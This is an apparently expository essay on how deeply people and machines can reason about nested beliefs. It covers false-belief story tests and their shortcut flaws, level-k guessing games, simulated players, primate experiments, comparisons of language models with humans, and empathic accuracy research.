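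A true-or-false question meant to test the ninth order has the same flaw. Wilson and colleagues shortened its chain from either end, in all sixteen possible ways, and fourteen of the shortened versions had the same answer as the full one. They found similar problems in more than half of the questions that O'Grady's team and one other team had used. Jones and colleagues used the Edinburgh stories, so their replication is open to the same objection.

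To avoid this problem, Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which most of the shortened chains lead to wrong answers. In one of them, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind blows it under the car, but Mary doesn't notice. Mum goes in to answer the door. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and Gran goes with her and suggests the study instead. On the way Mary meets Peter, and they put it on a shelf in the living room. After Mary leaves, Peter hides it in his bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks the drawing is.

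| Part of the chain a participant follows | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|
| Gran | The study |
| Dad on Gran | The kitchen |
| Mum on Dad on Gran | Under the car |
| Mary on Mum on Dad on Gran | Behind the bush |
| Peter on Mary on Mum on Dad on Gran (the full chain) | The little box |
| Peter only | The bedroom |
| Peter on Mary | The living room |

Mum, for example, went indoors when the drawing was under the car, so she thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is still there. The test is still slightly too easy, because someone who starts with Peter and stops after three or four people will also answer that the drawing is in the little box.

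In the first experiment, 66 people answered fifth-order questions about both old and new stories. They had the text in front of them and seven answers to choose from. They got 80 per cent right on the old stories and 17 per cent on the new ones, where guessing would score 14 per cent. Half of them could earn a $4 bonus for answering everything correctly, but the bonus made no significant difference on either kind of story.

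The second experiment used only the new stories, with 30 people in each group. One group got no bonus or help and scored 15 per cent. Wilson and colleagues offered the other group £10 for a perfect score and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. They also led this group to the hardest question in steps, asking first what Gran thinks, then what Dad thinks Gran thinks, and so on. This group scored 45 per cent.

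Allowing for guesses makes the scores easier to interpret. If a proportion *k* of people know the answer and the rest guess evenly among seven options, the expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 7.

A score of 45 per cent then means that about 36 per cent knew the answer, and a score of 15 per cent means that almost nobody did. The help also worked much better on the story about the drawing than on a longer one about rival chefs. Of the 30 people who received it, 19 answered the fifth-order question about the drawing correctly, but only 8 solved the chef story, which is no better than chance.

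The experiment cannot show which part of the help mattered. Money alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since the $4 bonus had no effect, though £10 is a larger sum. Writing things down and working up from Gran both reduce how much a person has to hold in mind at once, so the improvement is consistent with a limit on processing capacity. The improvement also shows that the limit on unaided performance can shift within a single session.

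Depth may not be the only thing that makes the new stories hard. Even with help, some adults gave wrong answers to second-order questions about them, although young schoolchildren can answer second-order questions about simpler stories. The answer key is also debatable. By the end, Peter has seen the drawing in Mary's hands, so he knows that it left the box, and he might well guess that the adults watched her take it. A participant who thought carefully enough to see this could be marked wrong.

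Two stories are not enough to establish a new limit, but they undermine the older evidence. A score of 80 per cent on the earlier kind of question doesn't show that people can follow five nested beliefs, and success at the seventh order in Edinburgh may not show that they can follow seven. The safest conclusion is that most adults can follow two nested beliefs in a complicated story, and many can go further if they have time, paper and a method.

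### How fast the possibilities multiply

Wilson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. Imagine a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places. A spectator who considers only what each player thinks has four possibilities in mind, since either player may be thinking of either place. If she goes on to consider what each player thinks the other is thinking, every possibility splits into two. With *A* people, *L* possible beliefs and *R* levels of nesting, the number of possibilities is

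A × L × (A × L − L)^(R − 1).

The first part, A × L, is the number of ways to choose one person and one belief. Each further level multiplies the total by A × L − L, because anyone except the person just mentioned could hold any of the *L* beliefs. Two players and two places give 4 possibilities at the first level and 4 × 2⁴ = 64 at the fifth. Three people with two possible beliefs give 6 × 4⁸ = 393,216 at the ninth level. The story about the drawing has five people and seven places, which gives 35 × 28⁴, or about 21.5 million, at the fifth level.

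The reader doesn't have to search through 21.5 million possibilities to answer the question, though, because she knows from the story who saw what. She can start with Gran and work back to Peter in five steps. The formula counts everything that could be true before the story rules anything out. The formula is a better guide to everyday life, where, as in van de Pol and colleagues' model, we seldom know exactly what other people have noticed.

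### Memory, grammar and need

If capacity limits people's understanding of nested beliefs, those with better working memory should handle such beliefs better. Arslan and colleagues tested this with 89 Turkish children aged four to eight. The children answered second-order false-belief questions and took two memory tests. In the simpler test they repeated lists of words, and in the harder one they also had to process information as they went. They also took a grammar test on sentences with the same depth of nesting, such as one about a monkey that is pushing a sheep that is pushing a monkey. Children who did well on the grammar test also tended to do well on the belief questions, but the harder memory test was the best predictor.

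Adults seem to depend on working memory too. Arslan and colleagues describe an experiment in which young adults had to do a demanding memory task while reasoning about stories. They did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones. Other young adults, who could give second-order questions their full attention, did not do worse on them.

Grammar could still set a separate limit. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of large collections of text, which found that people nest clauses no more than two deep in speech and three deep in writing. If sentences are the obstacle, people should do better when they watch events than when they hear someone describe them. O'Grady and colleagues found an effect of this kind. Students did slightly worse on questions about minds than on equally nested questions about other things when a narrator told the story, but not when actors performed it.

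Language can also help people think about nested beliefs. In another study that Arslan and colleagues cite, children aged six to nine did worse on a second-order task when it used fewer words. A sentence such as "Mary thinks that John thinks it is in the drawer" may help a child remember part of the problem while she works out the rest.

The arrangement of the parts matters more than their number. "He met the woman who sold the house that burned down" could go on indefinitely, because the listener can finish with each part before the next begins. "The house that the woman that he met sold burned down" states the same facts but is much harder to follow, because the listener has to keep the house and the woman in mind until their verbs arrive. Redshaw (2024), in *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, argues that thoughts about our own past and future pose the same difficulty. A person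 can easily foresee regretting a choice, which on his count involves three nested viewpoints because she imagines a future self looking back at a moment when another future was open, but few people could keep track of six.

Redshaw conjectures that evolution may have left people with a soft limit at about three levels because anything deeper brings little benefit. If this is also true of mindreading, people may stop at a certain depth because they rarely need more, and practice might take them further. It is also unclear whether thinking about time and thinking about minds depend on one general capacity for nesting. Redshaw describes an unpublished study of children aged three to eight in which success at a given depth in one was only weakly related to success at the same depth in the other.

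Some theories of communication imply that people constantly need deeply nested thoughts about each other's minds. If Mary waves her empty glass at Peter, then on one well-known account she wants him to know that she wants him to know that it is empty. That is a fourth-order thought, yet people understand such gestures easily. Either such thoughts are easier than the experiments suggest or people manage without them. Wilson and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think people often rely on part of the chain, or build on conclusions they have already reached. For example, a theatre audience can learn in one scene what a schemer wants his victim to believe, and take that as settled when the next scene adds someone else's suspicions.

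### Language models and nested beliefs

A machine with more working memory than a person should be able to follow more deeply nested beliefs. In a paper published in January 2026, Street and colleagues, including Dunbar, compared five language models with adults. They tested three Google models in February 2023, GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what machines can do today.

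The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. They took a model's answer to be whichever of "true" and "false" it gave the higher probability, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. They also collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, who each judged one statement.

The table gives the percentage of questions about mental states that people and the two best models answered correctly. The second column leaves out the reader's own state. The scores in the first row follow from the totals.

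| Order as the researchers count it | Order without the reader | Majority of people | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 3 | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| 5 | 4 | 98 | 82 | 77 |
| 6 | 5 | 82 | 93 | 71 |
| All | All | 90 | 89 | 84 |

The second column depends on how the researchers wrote the statements. The ninth-order question that Wilson and colleagues criticised comes from a closely related test and names nine mental states, all belonging to characters and not the reader. If the statements about the seven stories follow that pattern, the numbers in the first column need no conversion, and the deepest questions are sixth-order.

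The evidence is thin for Street and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 exceeded adults on the deepest statements. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56, against 46 for adults, and the researchers' own statistical test found no significant difference. The 56 answers also come from only 14 statements, each presented in four slightly different ways, so a lead of six answers amounts to about one and a half statements. One order lower, adults led by 55 to 46, and that difference was significant.

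The human scores don't show a limit near where one has been claimed either. People did equally well at the fourth and sixth orders, as the researchers count them, and best at the fifth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may start to think in a new way at the fifth order. But each order had only 14 statements, so it seems more likely that some sets were harder than others for reasons unrelated to nesting.

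The human scores also reflect the majority answer of a group, not the performance of a typical adult. About 50 people judged each version of each statement, and the researchers scored it as correct if the majority was right. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 51 people will be right about 93 per cent of the time. The average adult may therefore have done much worse than the table suggests, in which case GPT-4, which matched the group overall, did better than most individuals. Pooling can also lower the human score, because a statement that slightly more than half of the respondents get wrong counts as a complete failure. The individual responses are public, so researchers can make the fairer comparison between GPT-4 and individual adults.

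Shortened chains may have inflated everyone's scores. The stories follow the format of the Imposing Memory Task, and with only two possible answers, someone who follows part of a chain will often be right. The researchers checked the statements for ambiguous wording and missing mental states but don't mention checking for shortened chains. People in the study got 82 per cent of the deepest statements right, while unaided participants got 17 per cent of Wilson and colleagues' fifth-order questions right. Pooling and easier guessing account for some of that gap, and shortened chains could account for much of the rest. Both people and GPT-4 may have used these shortcuts, perhaps not equally often, so how they compare with each other is also uncertain.

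In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues wrote that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity" for theory of mind. The published abstract does not include this claim, and in the paper they call for tests in more varied and natural settings. That caution seems right, since small changes to ordinary false-belief stories had led models of that generation to make mistakes.

Jones and colleagues gave the Edinburgh stories to a version of GPT-3, an earlier model, that was trained only to predict text. On questions about minds, it did about as well as people up to the fourth order and then fell behind. Yet it correctly answered nearly all the seventh-order questions about matters such as ownership, so it could handle deep nesting as such. In human participants, by contrast, depth lowered accuracy more on those questions than on the ones about minds. Jones and colleagues conclude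 that people probably draw on something beyond patterns in language when they think about other minds.

Some of the models' failures had more to do with how they answered questions than with how well they understood minds. LaMDA, the smallest of the five models in the British comparison, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50 per cent. PaLM answered "true" 73 per cent of the time when the question offered that option first, and 47 per cent when it came second. Flan-PaLM is the same size as PaLM and had the same initial training, but Google had also trained it to follow instructions, though not specifically for theory of mind. It scored 84 per cent on mental states, compared with PaLM's 59. Neither team tested whether a model trained on first-order beliefs would improve on deeper ones.

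A better comparison would use new stories like the one about the drawing, in which a shortened chain usually leads to the wrong answer. The existing stories have been public since 2023, so a recent model may have been trained on them. The results would also depend on how much working the researchers allowed. People improved from 15 to 45 per cent when they had time, pen and paper, and a method, while GPT-4 had to answer at once. A model that can write out each step before it answers has something very like pen and paper for keeping track of Gran, Dad, Mum, Mary and Peter.

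## Strategic games and simulated players

In a competitive game, each player tries to predict the other's move, and the score shows who did it better. The move the other player actually makes shows whether a prediction was right. Players who take different numbers of reasoning steps also tend to make different moves, so researchers can estimate how many steps a player has taken.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

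In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If you expect the others to choose at random, their average will be about 50, so you should choose 33.3. If you expect them to have worked that out, you should choose 22.2, and if you expect them to choose 22.2, you should choose 14.8. After *k* steps the guess is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

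which gets closer and closer to 0. Zero is the game's equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chose it, nobody could do better by switching.

Economists call this level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without considering anyone else, and a level-*k* player makes the best reply to opponents who reason at level *k* − 1. The level is usually one higher than the order of thought. A level-1 player attributes no beliefs to anyone, but a level-2 player has the first-order thought that the others expect random guesses.

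In early experiments by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, guesses bunched near the numbers for one, two and three steps of reasoning. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that level-k and similar models often predict people's first moves in a game better than equilibrium does.

Reasoning further does not always bring a player closer to the right answer. Suppose half of a large group take one step of reasoning and guess 33.3, and the other half take two steps and guess 22.2. The average is 27.8, and two-thirds of that is 18.5. A player who reasons all the way to 0 misses by 18.5, while the one-step players miss by only 14.8. A player who takes three steps does exactly as well as those who took two. To win, a player has to judge how many steps the others will take.

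Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, built this judgement into a model. Players who take no steps choose at random. Everyone else believes that all the others take fewer steps than they do, and correctly estimates the proportions of those shallower players. The share of players who take *k* steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The table compares the two models' guesses when τ is 1.5.

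| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, averaging 50 | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A group like this would average about 33.5 under the cognitive hierarchy model, which makes the winning number about 22.3. Deeper thinkers in that model get closer to the winning number because they have a more complete picture of the group. A level-k player who takes four steps does as much nesting as a four-step thinker in the cognitive hierarchy model, but guesses far too low because he unrealistically assumes that everyone else has taken three.

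### How many steps people take

When groups first play the guessing game, their average guess is typically between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fits many other games too, though some groups reasoned considerably further.

| Players | Number of people | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
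| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Entrants to newspaper contests | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The game theorists took the most steps of reasoning, and their most common guess was 0, the equilibrium. Their average guess was 19.1, so the winning number would have been about 12.7, and those who guessed 0 lost. Many of them had apparently overestimated how many steps their colleagues would take. Among the chief executives, a guess of 25 would have been very close to the winning number.

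People may also reason only a few steps because they have trouble with the puzzle rather than with understanding other minds. When only two people play, the lower number always wins, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to it, so zero can't lose whatever the other player is thinking. Yet in this version, 24 students at a community college guessed 54.2 on average, and 24 students at Caltech, a highly selective university, guessed 21.7. Someone who picks 54 has missed the arithmetic, and thinking further about the opponent would not have corrected that mistake.

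Higher stakes seem to make people think further. In a variant of the game with a different equilibrium, players competing for $4 a round were estimated to take about twice as many steps as players competing for $1. But only 14 people played for the higher stake, and a $4 bonus made no significant difference in Wilson and colleagues' study, which used stories about nested beliefs. Camerer and colleagues also report that people sometimes take more steps when they have to say what they expect others to do. These players could already think further, and the question prompted them to do so.

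Practice also helps. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, its average guess moves close to 0, but players see each result and may just be following the numbers down without reasoning more deeply. The evidence for real improvement is better in turn-taking games. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, cite experiments in which training, prompts and feedback improved people's use of theory of mind or sped it up. Presentation also matters. Ben Meijering and colleagues replaced an abstract turn-taking game with a marble that rolls past trapdoors, and argued in 2011 that second-order reasoning in such games is "not that difficult".

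Top and colleagues nevertheless believe that there is "some hard upper limit" on the order any person can use. They attribute it to working memory, processing speed and the size of part of the brain's frontal lobe, all of which correlate with mindreading ability. These correlations make it plausible that mental capacity matters, but they don't show where the limit is. They need a maximum order for their logical model of lying, and suggest that 42 should be enough for any human interaction.

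The results of games can also show how much room there is to improve on ordinary human play. For five sets of games, Camerer and colleagues compared people's earnings with those of a hypothetical "clairvoyant" player who knew how often the others chose each move. The clairvoyant would have earned between 13 and 116 per cent more. A player who relied on the cognitive hierarchy model, with τ estimated from the other four sets, would have earned between 17 and 71 per cent of that extra money.

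A formula with one adjustable number, published in 2004, predicted strangers' choices well enough to earn more than the average person. It used no information about any particular opponent, only about how people in general tend to play. Some individuals may have done as well as the formula or better, but on average the players in these games could have earned a good deal more by predicting better.

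### When deeper reasoning pays

Researchers can't easily make people reason at a fixed depth, but they can program simulated players to do it. In 2013, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij had such players compete in four games. Players capable of first-order and second-order thoughts clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply. Third-order reasoning added a much smaller advantage.

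The benefit also depends on the setting. In later simulations, the three researchers had players negotiate over coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. Thinking about the other player's mind helped little when the situation stayed much the same from one negotiation to the next, because past behaviour was already a good guide. It helped more when the board and the chips kept changing.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked whether evolution would favour ever deeper reasoning. They created five kinds of player, from order 0 to order 4. An order-0 player tracks how often the opponent makes each choice. An order-1 player assumes that the opponent does this and tries to work out what the opponent expects. Players of order 2 and above assume that the opponent reasons less deeply than they do, but have to learn how deeply.

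Each kind of player played every other kind at two games, up to 512 times in a row. In hide and seek, the seeker wins if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins if they choose different places. The second is a coordination game in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the cinema and the other a football match.

In hide and seek, the deeper player always won on average. Order-0 players were almost always wrong about what an order-1 opponent would do next. But the winner's advantage shrank as the gap between the players grew, so an order-4 player had a smaller advantage over an order-0 opponent than an order-1 player did. Deeper players consider more explanations of the same few moves, so they take longer to find the right one.

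Depth helped much less in the coordination game. Pairs of order-0 players often failed to coordinate, as did pairs of order-1 players, but players above order 2 did no better than those at order 2. A player could also benefit from a more sophisticated partner. When two order-2 players met, one usually concluded that its partner was at order 0 and the other that its partner was at order 1. Both were wrong, but the mistake helped because one then led and the other followed.

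Devaine and colleagues then let each kind of player multiply in proportion to its winnings. If all encounters were competitive, the order-4 players eventually took over. Once cooperation was common enough, the population usually settled into a mixture of orders 1 and 2. The result barely changed when the researchers added players who followed the equilibrium strategy and others who repeated whatever had worked before. It also did not depend on any penalty for growing a larger brain.

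The simulation gives a reason why people might reason only one or two orders deep even if deeper reasoning were biologically possible. It is weaker as an account of how humans evolved. Each player kept the same order for life, although people clearly adjust how hard they think, and the outcome depends on how much of ancestral life was cooperative. Social life also includes gossip, reputation and loyalty, which the two games leave out. If the account is right, a human ceiling at order 2 would reflect what was useful to our ancestors, and there would be no reason to expect a machine designed for other purposes to share it.

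Reasoning too deeply about other players can even do harm. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated players who benefit from seeing through a deceptive partner. But those that reason three steps deep also suspect partners who behave at random, because they take the randomness to be part of a plan to trick them. The paper suggests that something similar may help produce and sustain paranoia in people.

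### Hide and seek with zookeepers

According to *Evolution of a theory of mind*, the usual explanation is that theory of mind evolved because our ancestors' social lives became more complicated. If so, species that live in larger groups should be better mindreaders. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reading wild minds* with 39 animals from seven primate species, including lemurs, macaques, gorillas and chimpanzees.

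A familiar zookeeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal chose a hand by pointing to it or touching it. In the easiest condition, the keeper hid the fruit in the same hand 65 per cent of the time. In the other two, a computer program picked the hand. One program tracked how often the animal chose each hand and picked the one it was less likely to choose. The other modelled the animal as an opponent with simple beliefs and desires that was tracking the keeper in the same way.

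The animals did reasonably well when the keeper favoured one hand, but tended to lose to both programs, which adult humans had beaten in an earlier experiment. The researchers' analysis of the choice sequences found that brain volume, but not social group size, predicted whether a species learned in a way compatible with mindreading. This supports the view that theory of mind depends on general mental capacity and not only on having a busy social life. The evidence is limited because the study covered only seven species, and other aspects of an animal's way of life may vary with brain size.

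Oddly, species with larger brains did worse at the game. The researchers suggest that these animals may have thought the game was cooperative. An ape that thinks the keeper wants to feed it has a good reason to keep choosing the same hand, so that the keeper will know where to put the fruit. That is a reasonable belief about a zookeeper, but it was false in this game. A low score in a competitive game may therefore mean that the player misunderstood the opponent's aims, and the scores may underestimate how well some of the animals can read minds.

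### Poker and Diplomacy

Programs have also beaten expert humans without modelling them. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker in 2017, and their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Neither program studied its opponents' faces or histories to find their weaknesses, although poker players often describe their game as reading people. Each prepared by playing an enormous number of hands against copies of itself, until its strategy became very hard to exploit.

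In rock-paper-scissors, if you choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, nobody can beat you on average, however well they understand you. You also won't beat anyone on average, even someone who always plays rock. Poker is more complicated, and people make mistakes that lose them money against a sound strategy even if their opponent never notices a pattern. A near-equilibrium program can therefore win steadily without modeling the person it is playing.

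This approach is guaranteed to work only when there are two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. In the guessing game, the equilibrium choice of 0 usually loses. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them, a strategy that works well against copies of itself may fail with people who expect different behaviour.

Meta took account of this when it built Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and exchanges written messages with the other players. Cicero predicted people's moves using a model trained on human games. In 2022 Meta reported that Cicero had ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than once, over 40 online games. This is better evidence of modelling people than a win at poker, but Cicero also had to be good at tactics, and we can't tell from the ranking how much each skill contributed.

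### People and language models in the same games

In the most direct comparison so far, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had 251 people aged 18 to 36 and four language models play two games. They ran the models, all from 2025 or earlier, 2,099 times in total. The opponents in both games were algorithms, but the human participants thought they were playing against real people.

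In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when she doesn't. The employer algorithm tracked the employee's choices and also considered how its own past choices would shape what the employee expected. (Sohail and colleagues call that second thought second-order, but it is first-order in the count used here.)

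Sixty-seven people played 150 rounds each, and the models played 150 rounds in each of 399 runs. In some runs, the model was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The table gives average winnings as a share of the maximum. A player who tossed a coin in every round would score about 0.5.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | Not tested |
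| GPT-5 | 0.533 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 |

Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with the special prompt differed significantly from the human average. For GPT-5, the data are compatible with anything from a negligible difference to a human lead of more than half a standard deviation. But the people scored only a few points above chance. Because the algorithm added randomness to its choices, even a perfect predictor would have lost some rounds, and a game with such a narrow range of scores may not distinguish good players from excellent ones.

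With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek scored lower because it chose to work in only 1.4 per cent of rounds, and the employer learned to inspect it. Asking for a prediction before choosing raised the scores of all three models that received the instruction. Similarly, people sometimes reason further when they have to say what they expect others to do. The human participants did not get this help, so comparing their scores with GPT-4.1's best is slightly unfair to them.

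In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, participants played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. The level-0 opponent tended to repeat its own recent moves. The level-1 opponent predicted that the participant would repeat theirs, and the level-2 opponent predicted that the participant would reason at level 1.

| Opponent | What it expects the participant to play | What it plays | Best reply |
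|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | It has no expectation | Paper | Scissors |
| Level 1 | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Level 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

GPT-5 scored 1.58 standard deviations higher than people overall and beat their average against every opponent. A win counted as one point and a loss as minus one. For each extra level of sophistication in the opponent, people's average fell by 0.032 points a round, while GPT-5's rose by 0.057. Over 40 rounds, people would therefore score about two and a half points lower against the most sophisticated opponent than against the simplest, and GPT-5 about four and a half points higher. DeepSeek did worse than people, and its score fell steeply as the opponents became more sophisticated.

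GPT-5 must have been responding to what each opponent did, because its score changed with the opponent. Choosing at random, as an equilibrium player would, earns nothing on average against all three. Sohail and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate, from the sequence of moves, what level each player attributed to the opponent. GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent, as it should. People did so reliably against the level-0 opponent, only partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

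The statistical model classed 80 of the 184 people as capable of the deepest reasoning it allowed. By the end of each set of rounds, these 80 had identified the opponent's level better than chance, but GPT-5 was still more accurate at every level, so its advantage wasn't simply due to people who had barely tried. The estimates need some caution because the statistical model found no clear belief about the opponent in almost half of the rounds, and players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

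### What the rock-paper-scissors result leaves open

GPT-5 had two large advantages that have little to do with understanding minds. Before every move it received a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. It also had no time limit and could reason at length, while people had three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be fairer if people had the same record, or if the models had human limitations. Without such a change, people's memory might account for much of the gap, since a player who can't recall the last few moves has little evidence of the opponent's level.

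Another difference is that people played all three opponents in turn and had to drop what they had learned about the last one, while each run of GPT-5 met only one opponent and never had to adjust to a new one. To analyse the levels GPT-5 attributed to its opponents, the researchers combined three separate runs into one artificial participant.

Running a model hundreds of times makes its average score more precise, but the runs are nearly identical, and we can learn little from them about what other models would do. The people in the human sample differed, and in the inspection game those who took more account of the opponent's expectations earned more. Sohail and colleagues compared averages, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 would beat the best human player. An exceptionally good player could have outscored it without much affecting the human average.

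No opponent reasoned above level 2, and a player can beat even the level-2 opponent without thinking about minds. The three moves beat one another in a cycle, so three steps of reasoning lead back to the starting move. In the simplest version of the game, the best reply to a level-2 opponent is therefore the move that opponent has recently favoured, and a player who just copied that move would look like a level-3 thinker. GPT-5 adapted to all three opponents, which no single rule of this kind would achieve, but it could have found a separate pattern in each record of ten moves.

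An algorithm also keeps the same level for all 40 rounds, whereas people sometimes change level, get bored or try something odd to see what will happen. A program that identifies an algorithm's rule from ten moves may therefore do less well against a person, who may not be following a rule.

A better test would have people and models play against the same human opponents, with the same record of past moves and as much time as they wanted. The people tested should include some who have already proved exceptionally good at the game. Some of the opponents should reason at level 3 or 4, and the game should have more than three moves, so that copying an opponent's habits could no longer be mistaken for deep reasoning.

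## How accurately people and machines judge a particular person

Someone at a dinner table may be thinking about almost anything and may do nothing afterwards that reveals it, so researchers usually have to ask her what she was thinking to score a guess about it. A guess about an opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors is easier to score, because the opponent has only three options and shows her choice at once.

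### Guessing what someone was thinking

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual way of measuring empathic accuracy. One person, the target, watches a recording of his own conversation and stops it to write down each thought or feeling he remembers having had. Another person, the perceiver, guesses what the target wrote at each stop. Independent judges compare each guess with the target's entry and give it 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of available points earned. Barone and Hutchings later adapted the method to train students.

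Suppose a man wrote "I was worried that I was boring her". A perceiver's answer of "he was afraid she wasn't interested in him" would probably get 2 points, "he was nervous" might get 1, and "he wanted to go home" would get none.

*Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* explains that the correct answers more or less have to come from the person being judged, because thoughts and feelings are subjective. A man's friends can help settle whether he is talkative, but they can't say what he was thinking at a particular moment.

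Ickes has reported that strangers score about 20 per cent on average, close friends and married couples score up to about 35, and hardly anyone scores above 60. A stranger could score 20 per cent by reading one thought in five accurately, or by catching the general drift of two in five, and missing the rest. If the best perceivers score around 60, recordings like these contain a good deal that the average perceiver misses.

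Some of the remaining 40 per cent may be unattainable. A woman who nods at a friend's story while wondering whether she locked the car may give no sign of it. Targets also record only a short summary of a passing thought, which they may misremember, so the noise ceiling is probably below 100 per cent.

Knowing someone well doesn't guarantee a high score. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20.33 per cent when inferring their partners' thoughts, about the same as Ickes's strangers. The couples were mostly happy, averaging about 40 out of 45 on a measure of relationship quality. A direct comparison with Ickes's figures is risky because the studies used different conversations and judges. Partners' scores may also understate how accurate they could be. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* cites evidence that accuracy takes effort and falls when an accurate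 reading would threaten the relationship.

A simpler version of the method leaves out the written guesses. In *Not As Good as You Think?*, perceivers watched a video and continuously rated how the target felt, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The targets had already rated themselves in the same way. The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over two-second intervals and correlated the two series. The correlation measures how well a perceiver follows changes in the target's mood, but it is unaffected by constant errors. If a target rates three moments 3, 5 and 7 and the perceiver rates them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is perfect, even though the perceiver's ratings are two points too positive each time.

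Tests of emotion recognition are a poor substitute for tests of empathic accuracy. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) gave both kinds of test to 101 people, some of whom worked in the helping professions. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* reports that skill at recognising expressions was only weakly related to skill at inferring what four narrators had felt and thought while describing a bad experience. People's opinions of their own empathy can also be wrong. In *Not As Good as You Think?*, people who generally felt more positive emotion considered themselves more empathic but performed worse when tested.

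### Imagining a point of view, and asking about it

People often try to understand someone better by putting themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this habit in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and gave others no such instruction. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy.

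The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything slightly reduced it, although most people expected it to help. It made participants less egocentric: they relied less on their own tastes and knowledge, but what they used instead was no more accurate. For example, a husband who stops assuming that his wife shares his love of westerns may instead assume that she prefers romances because she is a woman, and be just as wrong.

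In the final experiment, participants who could talk to the other person and find out her views became more accurate, while those who only imagined her views did not. *Through a looking glass, darkly* similarly recommends getting the other person's perspective directly, where possible, instead of guessing. It adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. Imagining another person's views may still be worthwhile, since Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that it makes affective empathy more likely.

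These results suggest that the participants lacked evidence more than imagination. Asking a person a question can provide new information, while imagining their point of view rearranges what someone already believes about them. But such experiments favor asking, because the target's own report determines which answers are correct, and anyone who hears that report in advance has already learned some of the correct answers.

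The experiments also don't show that skill is unimportant. Telling people to imagine another viewpoint is different from giving them months of practice with feedback. If some of Ickes's perceivers score three times as high as others from the same kind of recording, it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the evidence they had. Luck and background knowledge explain some of it, but some people probably learn more from what they see and hear.

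### Machines that judge feelings from the same words

A machine that did better than people on the same recording would show that people had missed something in it. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Reading between the lines*. They gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives, and had 127 students judge the speakers' emotions from either the same transcripts or the original videos. The models matched or exceeded the students' accuracy for both positive and negative emotions.

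More evidence about the speakers can't explain this result, because the students who read had the same words, and those who watched also saw the speakers' faces and heard their voices. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of the information in the words.

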